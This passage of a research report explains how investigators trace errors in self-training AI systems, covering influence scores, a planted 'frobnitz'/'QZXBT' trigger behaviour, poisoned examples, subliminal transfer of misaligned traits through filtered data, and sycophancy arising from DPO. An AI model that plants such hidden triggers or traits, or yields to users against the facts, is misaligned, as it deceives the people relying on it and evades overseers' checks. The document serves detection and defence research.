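Δ_new = *A*Δ + *B*Δ₀, with *B* = −(η/*b*) Σₓ ∇ℓ(*x*) ∇log *P*(*x*)ᵀ

*A* represents the optimisation effect and *B* the sampling effect. The formula uses only the probability of each random pick, which has a gradient even though the pick itself does not. *B* multiplies Δ₀, the shift at the start of the round, rather than the current shift, because the policy generates all of a round's rollouts before the first training step.

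*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) splits the gradient in the same way for any deployed model that changes the data it later learns from. Developers usually have to estimate how the model will change the data, but in self-training they can calculate much of that change from the model's output probabilities.

With a single parameter and one step per round, Δ and Δ₀ are the same number, so each round multiplies the shift by *A* + *B*. The table shows how much of an early influence remains in an invented example with *A* = 0.9.

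| *B* | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 85% | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| 0 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.15 | 105% | 128% | 163% | 265% |

With *A* alone, 12% of the influence remains after 20 rounds. Setting *B* to 0.05 triples this to 36%, and setting it to 0.15 makes the influence grow to 2.65 times its original size. A negative *B* makes the influence fade faster. The sum *A* + *B* plays the same role as the factor *g* for mislabelled clouds, so an early influence grows when the sum is above 1.

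Sometimes a change carries forward only through the sampling effect. In the earlier example of a rare phrase that a reward preferred in 60% of direct comparisons, the model reproduced the mix of answers it had just trained on. Its previous parameters did not directly affect the new ones, so *A* was 0. A small increase in the phrase's frequency still grew by a factor of 1.2 per round, because the model wrote more answers with the phrase for the reward to select. An attribution method without *B* would show no effect from the increase after one round.

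The calculation works backwards from the final policy and scores every record in a single pass through the run. Like the trajectory formula, it needs the parameters and batches from every step. Liu and colleagues also simplify *P* by using the probability of an action in a given situation and ignoring how the changed policy alters which situations come up. This may understate the sampling effect. For example, a simulated robot that learns to stay upright will meet situations that a falling robot never reaches.

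### Records that seem harmful at first

In LunarLander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues removed single records, retrained the agent and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Some records looked harmful over a short period but improved the policy in the long run, including one that helped to stabilise the lander, while others looked helpful at first and did harm later. One-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode (one complete attempt at the game).

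An investigator who relied on the one-round method could therefore remove records that the model needed. To avoid this, the researchers built a filter called RINSE, which runs ordinary training for up to five rounds and scores every record by its effect on the last policy. It then goes back to the first policy, discards the most harmful records and trains again on the rest.

Across six standard tasks, RINSE needed about 43% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. In Ant, which simulates a four-legged robot, the best average reward was 1,643 with RINSE, 862 with the one-round filter and 734 without a filter. RINSE's advantage in Ant is uncertain because its standard error over three seeds was 409. The scoring and the second training pass made each round take 62% to 128% longer.

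Looking more than about five rounds ahead brought no further benefit, because the later policies had moved too far from the ones that generated the saved rollouts. A cause fifty rounds back is well beyond the range where anyone has shown that these scores work.

### How large the sampling effect is

RINSE leaves out *B* because Liu and colleagues found that including it made almost no difference in their main test. Removing a single record changes a policy too little to measure, so they removed random subsets of 4,096 records and repeated the training 32 times without each subset. The changed policy generated new rollouts each time. The table shows the rank correlation, across 100 such subsets, between the measured effect of removing a subset and the sum of its records' scores.

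| Scores | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF with *A* only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with *A* and *B* | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Following the shift through later steps clearly improved the scores. But even the best scores for Ant would rank two random subsets correctly only about 56% of the time, if scores and effects are roughly normally distributed.

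The nearly equal results with and without *B* are weaker evidence than they look, because the test covered only two consecutive rounds. The changed policy generated new rollouts just once, so *B* could affect the results only once. In the invented example, a *B* of 0.05 raises the remaining influence after one round from 90% to 95%. That difference would be easy to miss in a test with standard errors of about 0.03, but after 20 rounds it makes the remaining influence three times what it would be without *B*.

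The researchers also prove an upper limit on the sampling effect relative to the optimisation effect over many rounds. When the learning rate is small, this limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, the proof assumes that the learning rate falls quickly, to half its initial value in the second later round, a third in the third, and so on. If *B* started at 0.05 in the invented example and shrank at this pace, it would add about 22% to the remaining influence after 20 rounds instead of tripling it. The proof is much less reassuring for a run with a constant learning rate.

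In FrozenLake, the sampling effect did seem to matter. The scores had a correlation of 0.687 with the measured leave-one-out effects when they included *B* and 0.461 when they did not. The standard error was 0.16 for the scores without *B*, so chance could explain part of the gap. TracIn reached 0.538. The learning rate was 50 times as high as in Ant and the loss surface was much flatter, and both make *B* more important relative to *A*. Liu and colleagues say that the sampling effect need not be small, and that it is an open question when it dominates.

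Self-training can add a path of influence that *B* does not cover. In FrozenLake, the rules determine the reward, so the same move in the same game always earns the same amount. When a model rewards itself by majority vote, the reward for an answer depends on the model's other answers. Changing the policy therefore changes the reward for the same rollout, but *B* only accounts for how often the rollout appears. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) finds that when a single model supplies its own rewards, the rewards stay closely tied to the model's confidence and increasingly favour wrong answers. RL-IF has not been tested on models that reward themselves, and its results on games probably understate the feedback in such systems.

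A developer who saved all the rollouts can separate the optimisation effect from the sampling effect by retraining twice without the suspected record. The first run reuses the saved later rollouts, so it shows only the optimisation effect. The second run lets the changed policy generate new rollouts, so it shows both effects, and the difference between the two results comes from sampling. *D'BEAST* (2026) replays saved training logs of driving agents exactly, and can leave out either a whole update or only the penalty attached to a bad event. Removing only the penalty shows whether the agent's later decisions depended on it.

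### A planted behaviour with a known cause

The RL-IF experiments test whether scores predict how well a policy performs, but an investigator usually wants to know which rollouts taught a particular behaviour. Nautiyal (2026) tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to write the meaningless string "QZXBT" whenever a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz".

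Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model on ten examples of the behaviour for 200 steps, so that reinforcement learning would have something to strengthen. He then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with 16 rollouts each. During the first 200 steps, a program chose about half of the rollouts at random and gave them a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". Roughly 1,500 of the 16,000 rollouts received the bonus, and an attribution method should find these. After three runs that differed only in their random seed, the model wrote "QZXBT" in response to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

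Nautiyal had checked in an earlier, closely matched setup that the bonus rollouts taught the behaviour. When he trained again without them, the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, did not change the share on any seed. With 20 test prompts, the drops are seven, three and six prompts, so their exact size is uncertain, but the contrast with random removal is convincing. On the first seed, the model still wrote "QZXBT" for about 65% of the prompts after the removal, because it had also learned the behaviour from the ten examples. The earlier setup gave the bonus throughout training, and he did not repeat the removal test in the main setup.

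### Gradient size as a false signal

Nautiyal first compared the gradient of each training step with the gradient for writing "QZXBT". As a control, he ranked the steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour. Each method selected as many rollouts from the top of its ranking as had received the bonus, and the table shows what share of the selected rollouts had received it.

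| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the gradient for "QZXBT" | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random choice from all rollouts | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Expected from a random choice within the early window | 47.2% | 46.8% | 43.2% |
| Best possible with one gradient per step | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.1% |

Gradient size, the control, did about as well as the result in the first row, and on two seeds it matched or beat the best of three targeted methods. The first row is therefore not clear evidence of success, even though it is more than four times as good as chance.

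This happens because, in GRPO, a group of four rollouts with equal rewards contributes nothing to the step. When only some of the four receive a bonus, their rewards differ and the group produces a gradient. Large gradients therefore marked the steps in which the bonus was active, but did not show what the model learned from those steps.

All the rollouts in a step also shared one recorded gradient, so no method could distinguish the rollouts that caused the behaviour from the others in the same step. Within the first 200 steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. An investigator who already knew that the behaviour arose in those steps would have done slightly better by picking rollouts from them at random than by using any of these rankings over the whole run.

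### Fluency and changing verdicts

To distinguish rollouts within a step, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each one, using a checkpoint from step 100. The training logs contained only hashes of the original rollouts, so he had the model write new ones. He scored a method by how often it ranked a rollout with "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

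This time a different shortcut explained the results. At step 100, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained "QZXBT", so the model assigned low probability to responses without it. On seed 2, ranking the rollouts by fluency (the average log-probability of their tokens) scored 0.724, while two versions of the gradient comparison scored 0.669 and 0.652, and gradient size scored 0.721. Fluency did at least as well as every gradient method in the same test on all three seeds.

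Nautiyal then adjusted the scores for fluency. He also built a cleaner target by comparing a sentence containing "QZXBT" with the same sentence with a neutral word in its place. For two of the models, he repeated the test with a second set of responses from the same checkpoint.

| Model and set of responses | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 0, main set | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| Seed 0, other set | 0.446 | 0.667 |
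| Seed 1, main set | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| Seed 1, other set | 0.526 | 0.581 |
| Seed 2, main set | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Someone who tested only seed 0 would have concluded that the gradient's direction contains no information about the behaviour. On seed 1, one set of responses suggested that it contains some, with a 95% interval from 0.548 to 0.700. The other set from the same model gave 0.526, with an interval that included 0.5. The intervals did not account for this difference between sets because each covered only the variation within one set. Nautiyal had decided in advance that success required direction to beat both chance and gradient size with a sufficiently narrow interval. None of the three seeds met this standard.

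Supervised training has a similar problem. Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray (2025) report in *f-INE* that the same example can seem critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. They redefine influence as a statistical test that accounts for this randomness, and their method detected poisoned examples that had shifted the opinions in Llama-3.1-8B's responses. The method might make influence estimates in reinforcement learning more stable, but their experiment used a fixed set of instructions and responses, where the sampling effect is absent.

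### The signal in single tokens

One of Nautiyal's results held on all three seeds. He compared the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone with a target built from places where the model had written "QZXBT" in its responses. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, with all three intervals well above zero. When he used a target in which he had placed "QZXBT" at the start of a reply himself, the similarities were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. A token's context evidently affects its gradient so much that a badly chosen target can point in the wrong direction.

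The signal probably disappears in whole responses because "QZXBT" makes up only a few of their tokens. Matlin and colleagues found something similar in ordinary text, where toxic passages were easier to trace than the documents that contained them. But agreement between two gradients for the same string does not show that the method can identify the rollouts from which the model learned it, and Nautiyal calls the result a lead and not a validated method.

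He turned his findings into a checklist, which his test software, BehaviorTrace, implements.

| Check | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Compare with a ranking by gradient size alone | Crediting a method for finding the steps with the largest updates |
| Calculate the best possible score and the chance level beforehand | Running a test in which no method could do well |
| Confirm that the recorded gradient covers the relevant parameters | Searching where the behaviour cannot appear |
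| Build the target from real responses | Comparing with a gradient from the wrong context |
| Compare with a ranking by fluency and adjust for it | Confusing typical responses with guilty ones |
| Use several seeds and several sets of responses | Trusting a verdict that the next test would reverse |

The third check comes from his own mistake. An early version of the software recorded only the model's first 65,536 parameters, which covered the entries for about 43 tokens in its vocabulary and none of the trigger tokens. The final version compresses the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers.

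The study is the work of a single author and covers only one model family, one reinforcement learning algorithm and one planted string. It applied the test on separate rollouts to only one kind of gradient comparison, and only at step 100. The effect of gradient size depends on how GRPO scales its rewards, so it may differ with PPO. The behaviour also began with supervised examples, so the bonus rollouts were never its only cause. Larger models or other methods may do better, but the checks apply to them too.

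### Selecting data and finding a culprit

Liu and colleagues used attribution scores to improve training, but Nautiyal could not reliably use them to find the rollouts that caused an error. These results are compatible because filtering data can work with much less accurate scores than tracing an error to specific rollouts requires.

Suppose a buffer holds 10,000 records whose scores and true effects are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.2. The 1,000 records with the worst scores are, on average, 0.35 standard deviations more harmful than the average record, so a filter that discards them may improve the policy over many rounds. But the single most harmful record has only about a 30% chance of being among those 1,000. It has about a 1% chance of being among the ten worst-scoring records, so a person who reads only those ten to find the cause of an error will almost certainly miss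 it.

Better performance after filtering is therefore not evidence that the scores identified the source of an error. Shu and colleagues' filter also favours solutions that resemble the ones people prefer, so it could improve performance even if none of the discarded solutions had caused a specific error.

Attribution scores are most useful for choosing a group of rollouts to test. A large enough group can include most of the rollouts that caused the error, even when the scores rank the rollouts within it poorly. *D'BEAST* cites work in which Deshmukh and co-workers sorted an agent's experiences into clusters and retrained the agent with one cluster left out at a time. In self-training, natural groups would be the rollouts from one round, one reward signal or one kind of prompt.

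For a planted string like "QZXBT", a text search finds the candidate examples with less computation than any gradient method. The scores would be more useful for behaviours with no fixed wording, such as flattery. For these, the software library *Bergson* (2026) has the model write several responses, and a second model rates how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The library uses the ratings as rewards in a GRPO loss and takes the gradient of this loss as the target. Researchers have used it to trace emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Filtering out the data it identified reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier built to detect harmful text, and sometimes more. This is good evidence that the filtered data contributed as a group, but it doesn't show which examples were responsible.

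## Causes that no training example shows

Data attribution gives an investigator a list of examples to read, which helps only if a person can recognise the cause in them. In the goblin case, OpenAI could find the relevant examples with a text search. In other cases, the examples contain a signal that no reader can see, each one contributes too little to notice, or the cause is a missing example. The investigator then has to rely on provenance, comparisons between models, and retraining.

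### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only answers in a strict number format, so no mention of owls could get through. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on these numbers. The student's preference for owls rose substantially.

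The same effect appeared with other animals and with trees. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

Harmful traits transferred too. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the training data. In a more realistic test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning for maths problems. The researchers trained a student only on reasoning that was harmless and reached the correct answer, and the student still became misaligned. STaR filters less strictly, because it checks only the final answer.

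Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no sign of the traits. The language models they used as classifiers couldn't reliably detect the traits either.

### Why the starting point matters

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced GPT-4.1 nano students but not Qwen2.5 students. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The abstract of the Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, adds that the effect also occurs between base models with closely matched behaviour. Self-training nearly always meets this condition, since the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints.

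Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single gradient step. For a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The teacher and student start from the same parameters. Training moves the teacher by a small step Δ_T, which lowers its loss on, say, questions about owls.
2. This step also changes the teacher's output on a number sequence, by about *J*Δ_T. *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes.
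3. The student trains to match that output. One gradient step moves its parameters by Δ_S = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ_T, where η is the learning rate.
4. The dot product of the two steps is Δ_S·Δ_T = η‖*J*Δ_T‖². A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

Because Δ_T points in the direction that lowers the owl loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any input, whatever its subject.

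An invented model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this happens. Both start at 0. The model's score for "owl" is *a* + *b*, and its output on a number task is *a* − 2*b*. Training a teacher to raise its owl score sets both parameters to 0.1, which changes its number output to −0.1. A student that also starts with both parameters at 0 then trains to produce −0.1 on the number task. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 sets *a* to −0.01 and *b* to 0.02, which raises its owl score to 0.01, although its training included no questions about owls. If the student's number output were *a* + 2*b* instead, training toward the same −0.1 would lower its owl score to −0.03.

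The theorem assumes a shared starting point and a sufficiently small step, and it guarantees only the direction of the change. Real students take many steps and train only on the numbers that the teacher happened to generate, so the theorem helps explain the transfer but doesn't predict its size.

### The dispute over LoRA

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. The add-on to each table of parameters is the product of two thin tables, and their width, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be.

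In their experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was strongest at a medium rank, weaker at much lower and much higher ranks, and absent when the researchers trained all the parameters. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64.

It also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, at rank 32.

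| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

In each column, the student trained with the same prompt has the highest rate. When the researchers switched the add-on off at the word "Qwen" and left it on everywhere else, the preference almost vanished. A developer who tests a model with a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss the trait.

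Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, dispute that LoRA is necessary. They added a fixed vector to the teacher's internal vectors while it wrote the numbers, instead of instructing it to love owls. With this stronger signal, traits transferred in four model families, and they still transferred when the researchers trained all the parameters. This doesn't overturn the result of Nief and colleagues, whose teachers had only a prompt. Morgulis and Hewitt also cite a July 2026 post by Lawrence Feng, which reports transfer at every LoRA rank once the learning rate and amount of data suit that rank.

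LoRA is probably not required, but the effect is fragile in open models. Nief and colleagues could not examine the strong results that Cloud and colleagues got through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models. Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter, because LoRA is very common.

### Ten generations of owls

A single step of transfer doesn't show whether a trait would survive many rounds of self-training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a preference for owls through ten rounds. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write numbers. In each round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers from the previous round.

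Averaged over three such chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first generation, the rate fell by about 10% per round on average, equivalent to a factor *g* of 0.9 for the mislabelled clouds.

A behavioural test can miss a trait that a model still carries. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students no longer mentioned owls, but their internal vectors had still moved in the same direction as those of the owl-loving teachers, by about 27% as much. The researchers then took the difference between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original model's internal vectors. With this change, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system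 prompt.

The decay rates may not be typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the number filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, this share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight had an equally strong preference for owls. In another chain, few examples passed the filter because the teacher answered mostly in words, and the trait did not transfer. Each generation also started from a fresh copy of the model, whereas many self-training systems continue from their latest parameters. Vo and colleagues suggest testing whether a trait could grow instead of fading in such systems.

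### Finding or blocking a hidden signal

Testing a student only for its teacher's trait may not be enough, so an investigator should test for a whole family of related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much each of 30 traits changed in students of many different teachers. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), the log-probability of some other trait rose more than that of the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make a student prefer green.

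*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that students still acquired traits from paraphrased data in many settings, so rewriting the data is not a dependable defence. Freezing some of the model's layers only partly reduced transfer, and freezing more made the student worse at its intended task. Liminal training, a modified form of fine-tuning, reduced transfer while preserving much of what the student was supposed to learn.

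Some methods can identify a trait that investigators don't know beforehand. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) keeps the model's parameters fixed and searches for a system prompt that would make the model produce the suspicious data. When this data was mixed with unrelated data, the prompt named the teacher's trait as long as the mixture still affected the student.

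Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, compare parameter changes instead. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher, each for a different task. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the base model on each one. The skills that a student learns vary from task to task, but the trait should appear in every update to about the same degree. STIFLE therefore looks for a direction that is consistent across the updates:

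trait direction ∝ *S*⁻¹ × average update

*S* measures how the updates vary around their average. If the directions vary independently, the formula divides each direction's average strength by its variance. Suppose that in three updates the trait has strengths 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a skill has strengths 2, 6 and 10. The skill is six times as strong on average, but its ratio is only 0.56, compared with 150 for the trait.

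Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, computer code and news summaries. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine tasks' updates and removed it from that task's update. Removing it at the right strength eliminated the preference without harming performance on the task. Large changes along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait without anyone asking about animals.

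The method always produces some direction, so a person still has to check whether it represents a trait. Egan and colleagues tried it only on Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA at rank 8, and with teachers that had the same instruction for every task. The method could miss a trait that a teacher shows only in certain situations.

The most useful evidence is a record of which checkpoint wrote the data. The investigator can test that checkpoint for unwanted traits, using the system prompt from training. They can also train two student models on the suspicious data, one built on the checkpoint's base model and one on an unrelated model. If only the student that shares the checkpoint's base model acquires the trait, the cause is probably a hidden signal in the data and not visible content that a reader missed.

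### A cause spread over the whole dataset

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO training on preference pairs and 32% of the time afterwards.

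The researchers found no example of the behaviour in the training set, which contained about 260,000 pairs of responses. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with several turns. A user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and in those the model had usually missed something and both responses complied. The data didn't seem to reward agreement in general either, since 5.9% of accepted responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, that response was accepted only 10.6% of the time.

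The researchers then ranked the pairs by differences in internal vectors, the method that had traced harmful compliance in OLMo 2. Removing up to 60,000 pairs did not reduce the behaviour. A second method, meant to find the 25,000 pairs most likely to teach the behaviour, did at most slightly better than choosing pairs at random.

The cause was the pair of models that had written the responses. For 125,000 of the prompts, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the accepted response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected response. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained only on these pairs gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate was 0.6%.

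They repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Training on the accepted responses alone produced less than half the increase, so most of it came from the contrast between the two writers.

A hypothetical example shows how such a signal can be too weak to detect in any single pair but strong across the dataset. Suppose each pair pushes the model towards giving in by an amount equal to 1% of the random variation between pairs. The overall effect is then towards giving in for only 50.4% of the pairs, so ranking them is barely better than guessing. Over *n* pairs, the pushes add up in proportion to *n*, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √*n*. Their ratio is therefore 0.01 × √*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 pairs and 3.5 for 125,000.

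In the real data, a random 75,000 of the 125,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect. A developer could therefore delete more than 70% of the whole training set and see no improvement. If removing data doesn't fix such a behaviour, that is not good evidence that the data didn't cause it.

Blank and colleagues could still narrow down the cause through provenance and retraining. They tested the checkpoints before and after DPO, trained separately on each source of pairs, and measured the behaviour of the models that generated the pairs. Swapping the labels confirmed the diagnosis, but it doesn't fix the problem because it also trains the model to prefer the weaker model's answers. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured the behaviour only on multiple-choice questions.

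A self-training system could easily recreate these conditions. If a developer always prefers the newest checkpoint's answers to an older one's, training will probably reinforce every consistent difference between the two, including unwanted ones.

### Rare cases that disappear

Sometimes the cause is missing from the data. Suppose one sky photograph in 1,000 shows smoke from a wildfire, and each round trains only on 1,000 new examples that the previous model generated. The chance that a round contains no smoke is

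(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 37%

A model that reproduces only what its training data contains will then never generate smoke, and neither will its successors. Smoke that survives the first round can still disappear in a later one. The table shows the chance that smoke has disappeared, assuming that each model otherwise reproduces the mix of its training data exactly.

| Round | 1,000 examples per round | 10,000 examples per round |
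|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |
| 20 | 91% | 40% |

Chance alone causes this loss, without a wrong label or a biased reward. The average over many runs doesn't reveal it, because smoke becomes more common in the few runs where it survives, which keeps the average at one in 1,000. A high confidence threshold would speed up the loss. The table is only a rough guide, because real networks can sometimes produce outputs that weren't in their training data, and a system that keeps its old parameters forgets more slowly.

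*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes this process and calls it model collapse. When language models were trained on text from their predecessors, rare content disappeared first. Later generations became less varied and eventually produced poor text.

The main reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, came the same year. In it, Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-workers argued that the experiments had thrown away the old data in every round, which developers need not do. Their own models did not collapse when they kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. For a simple linear model, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas accumulating data keeps the error below about 1.64 times its value after the first round.

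This remedy has held up reasonably well. Vo and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still describe pairing synthetic data with real data as the way to avoid collapse. But the guarantee concerns average error, and a rare case can become too diluted to learn even if it stays in the collection. If a collection grows from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and contains a single photograph of smoke, a random training set of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of including it.

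Developers may also struggle to tell which data is real. Vo and colleagues note that models generate a growing share of the text on the web, so a developer can create a self-training loop unintentionally. Self-training can narrow the data well before any collapse, as it did in the vision models that trained on their own answers.

Attribution scores rank only the examples in the training data, so they can't reveal that smoke photographs are missing. The investigator instead counts the smoke photographs in each round's saved data, starting with the original examples. The sample has to be large, because a kind of photograph that never appears among 1,000 examples could still make up 0.3% of the data. If nobody saved the data, the investigator can test each checkpoint on a fixed set of human-labelled smoke photographs to find when the classifier stopped recognising smoke. Retraining with the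 missing photographs restored then tests whether their absence caused the error.

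## Tracing errors in agents that rewrite their own notes, prompts or code

Some self-training systems store part of what they learn as text. An agent may save notes about earlier tasks, revise the instructions in its own prompt, write new tools or edit the program that runs it. An investigator can read a wrong note directly, unlike an assumption hidden in the parameters. They can also test the note's effect by deleting it, putting it back and replaying the task each time, without a training run.

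Finding the right sentence can still be hard. An ordinary program usually stops with an error message where something goes wrong, but an agent can carry on without one, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

### Walking back from the failure

Suppose an agent manages the cameras that supply the sky classifier's photographs, and it keeps 200 notes about them. One morning it reports a clear sky over camera 3, although the photograph shows thin cloud. If the developer's log records what each step read and wrote, the investigator can work backwards:

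1. Find the step that produced the wrong report and list the notes it read.
2. Look up the step that wrote each of those notes and list what that step had read. Repeat this until the trail reaches information from outside, such as a photograph, a tool's output or a user's message.
3. Restore the agent to its state just before the failure, remove some of the suspected notes and replay the step.

The log shows only which notes might have caused the failure, because the agent may have ignored most of what it read. If the log doesn't rule out any of the 200 notes, the investigator can halve the list with each replay, as in the search through checkpoints. The first replay leaves out 100 notes. If the failure disappears, the cause is among those 100, so the next replay leaves out only 50 of them. If the failure remains, those 100 notes stay out and the search continues among the other 100. Eight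 replays narrow 200 notes to one, and five are enough if the log has already cut the list to 25.

The search takes longer if the outcome is partly random or if several notes are involved.

| Cause of the failure | What the search finds | Replays |
|---|---|---|
| One note, in every run | The note | 8 |
| One note, in half of all runs | The note, with a probability of at least 94% | About 36 on average, 56 at most |
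| Either of two notes | One note, but the failure continues without it until a second search finds the other | About 16 |
| Two notes in combination | One note, and the failure stops without it, while a second search finds the other | About 16 |

The second row assumes up to seven replays per test. If the note is still in memory, the chance of seven successes in a row is below 1%, and a single failure ends the test early.

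Sometimes no single entry is responsible for an error, and the investigator has to replace whole groups of entries to find the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment with repeated cooperation games in which replacing nearly all of the 80 recorded rounds with invented cooperative ones raised one model's rate of cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%.

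Removing a note also shortens the history, which alone may change the agent's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore list neutral text of the same length as one possible control. The replacement should also keep the original's source label, because the label can affect behaviour too. In another experiment they cite, researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them word for word as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which the models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

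### Notes derived from a wrong note

Suppose the search leads to note 12, which the agent wrote after one overexposed photograph. By then, the agent had used it to write other entries:

| Entry | Content | Read before writing |
|---|---|---|
| Note 12 | Pale patches in camera 3's photographs are glare | One overexposed photograph |
| Note 47 | Camera 3 had no thin cloud this week | Note 12 |
| Note 90 | Camera 3 needs no cloud check | Note 47 |
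| Script | Labels all photographs from camera 3 "clear" | Note 90 |

If the developer deletes only note 12, the script will still label every photograph "clear". The agent may also infer from note 47 that pale patches are glare and write note 12 again.

Deleting every entry that leads back to note 12 would often remove too much. If the agent reads 40 notes before it writes a new one, nearly everything it writes later will lead back to note 12, including correct notes based on other evidence. The developer can get a better answer by restoring the agent to the moment before it wrote note 12, supplying a corrected version and letting it repeat all the later work. Any later note that disappears or changes may have depended on the mistake, although some will differ by chance.

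Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish the two effects these tests measure. Editing the agent's history just before the failure measures a direct effect, which is what the agent does differently when it sees different text. Restarting from before the mistake measures the total effect, including the files and notes that the mistake changed. Correcting the history but keeping the damaged files would create a situation that could never have occurred.

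An agent's earlier mistakes can make its later work much worse. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software one after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier changes.

### Checking that the replay matches the original run

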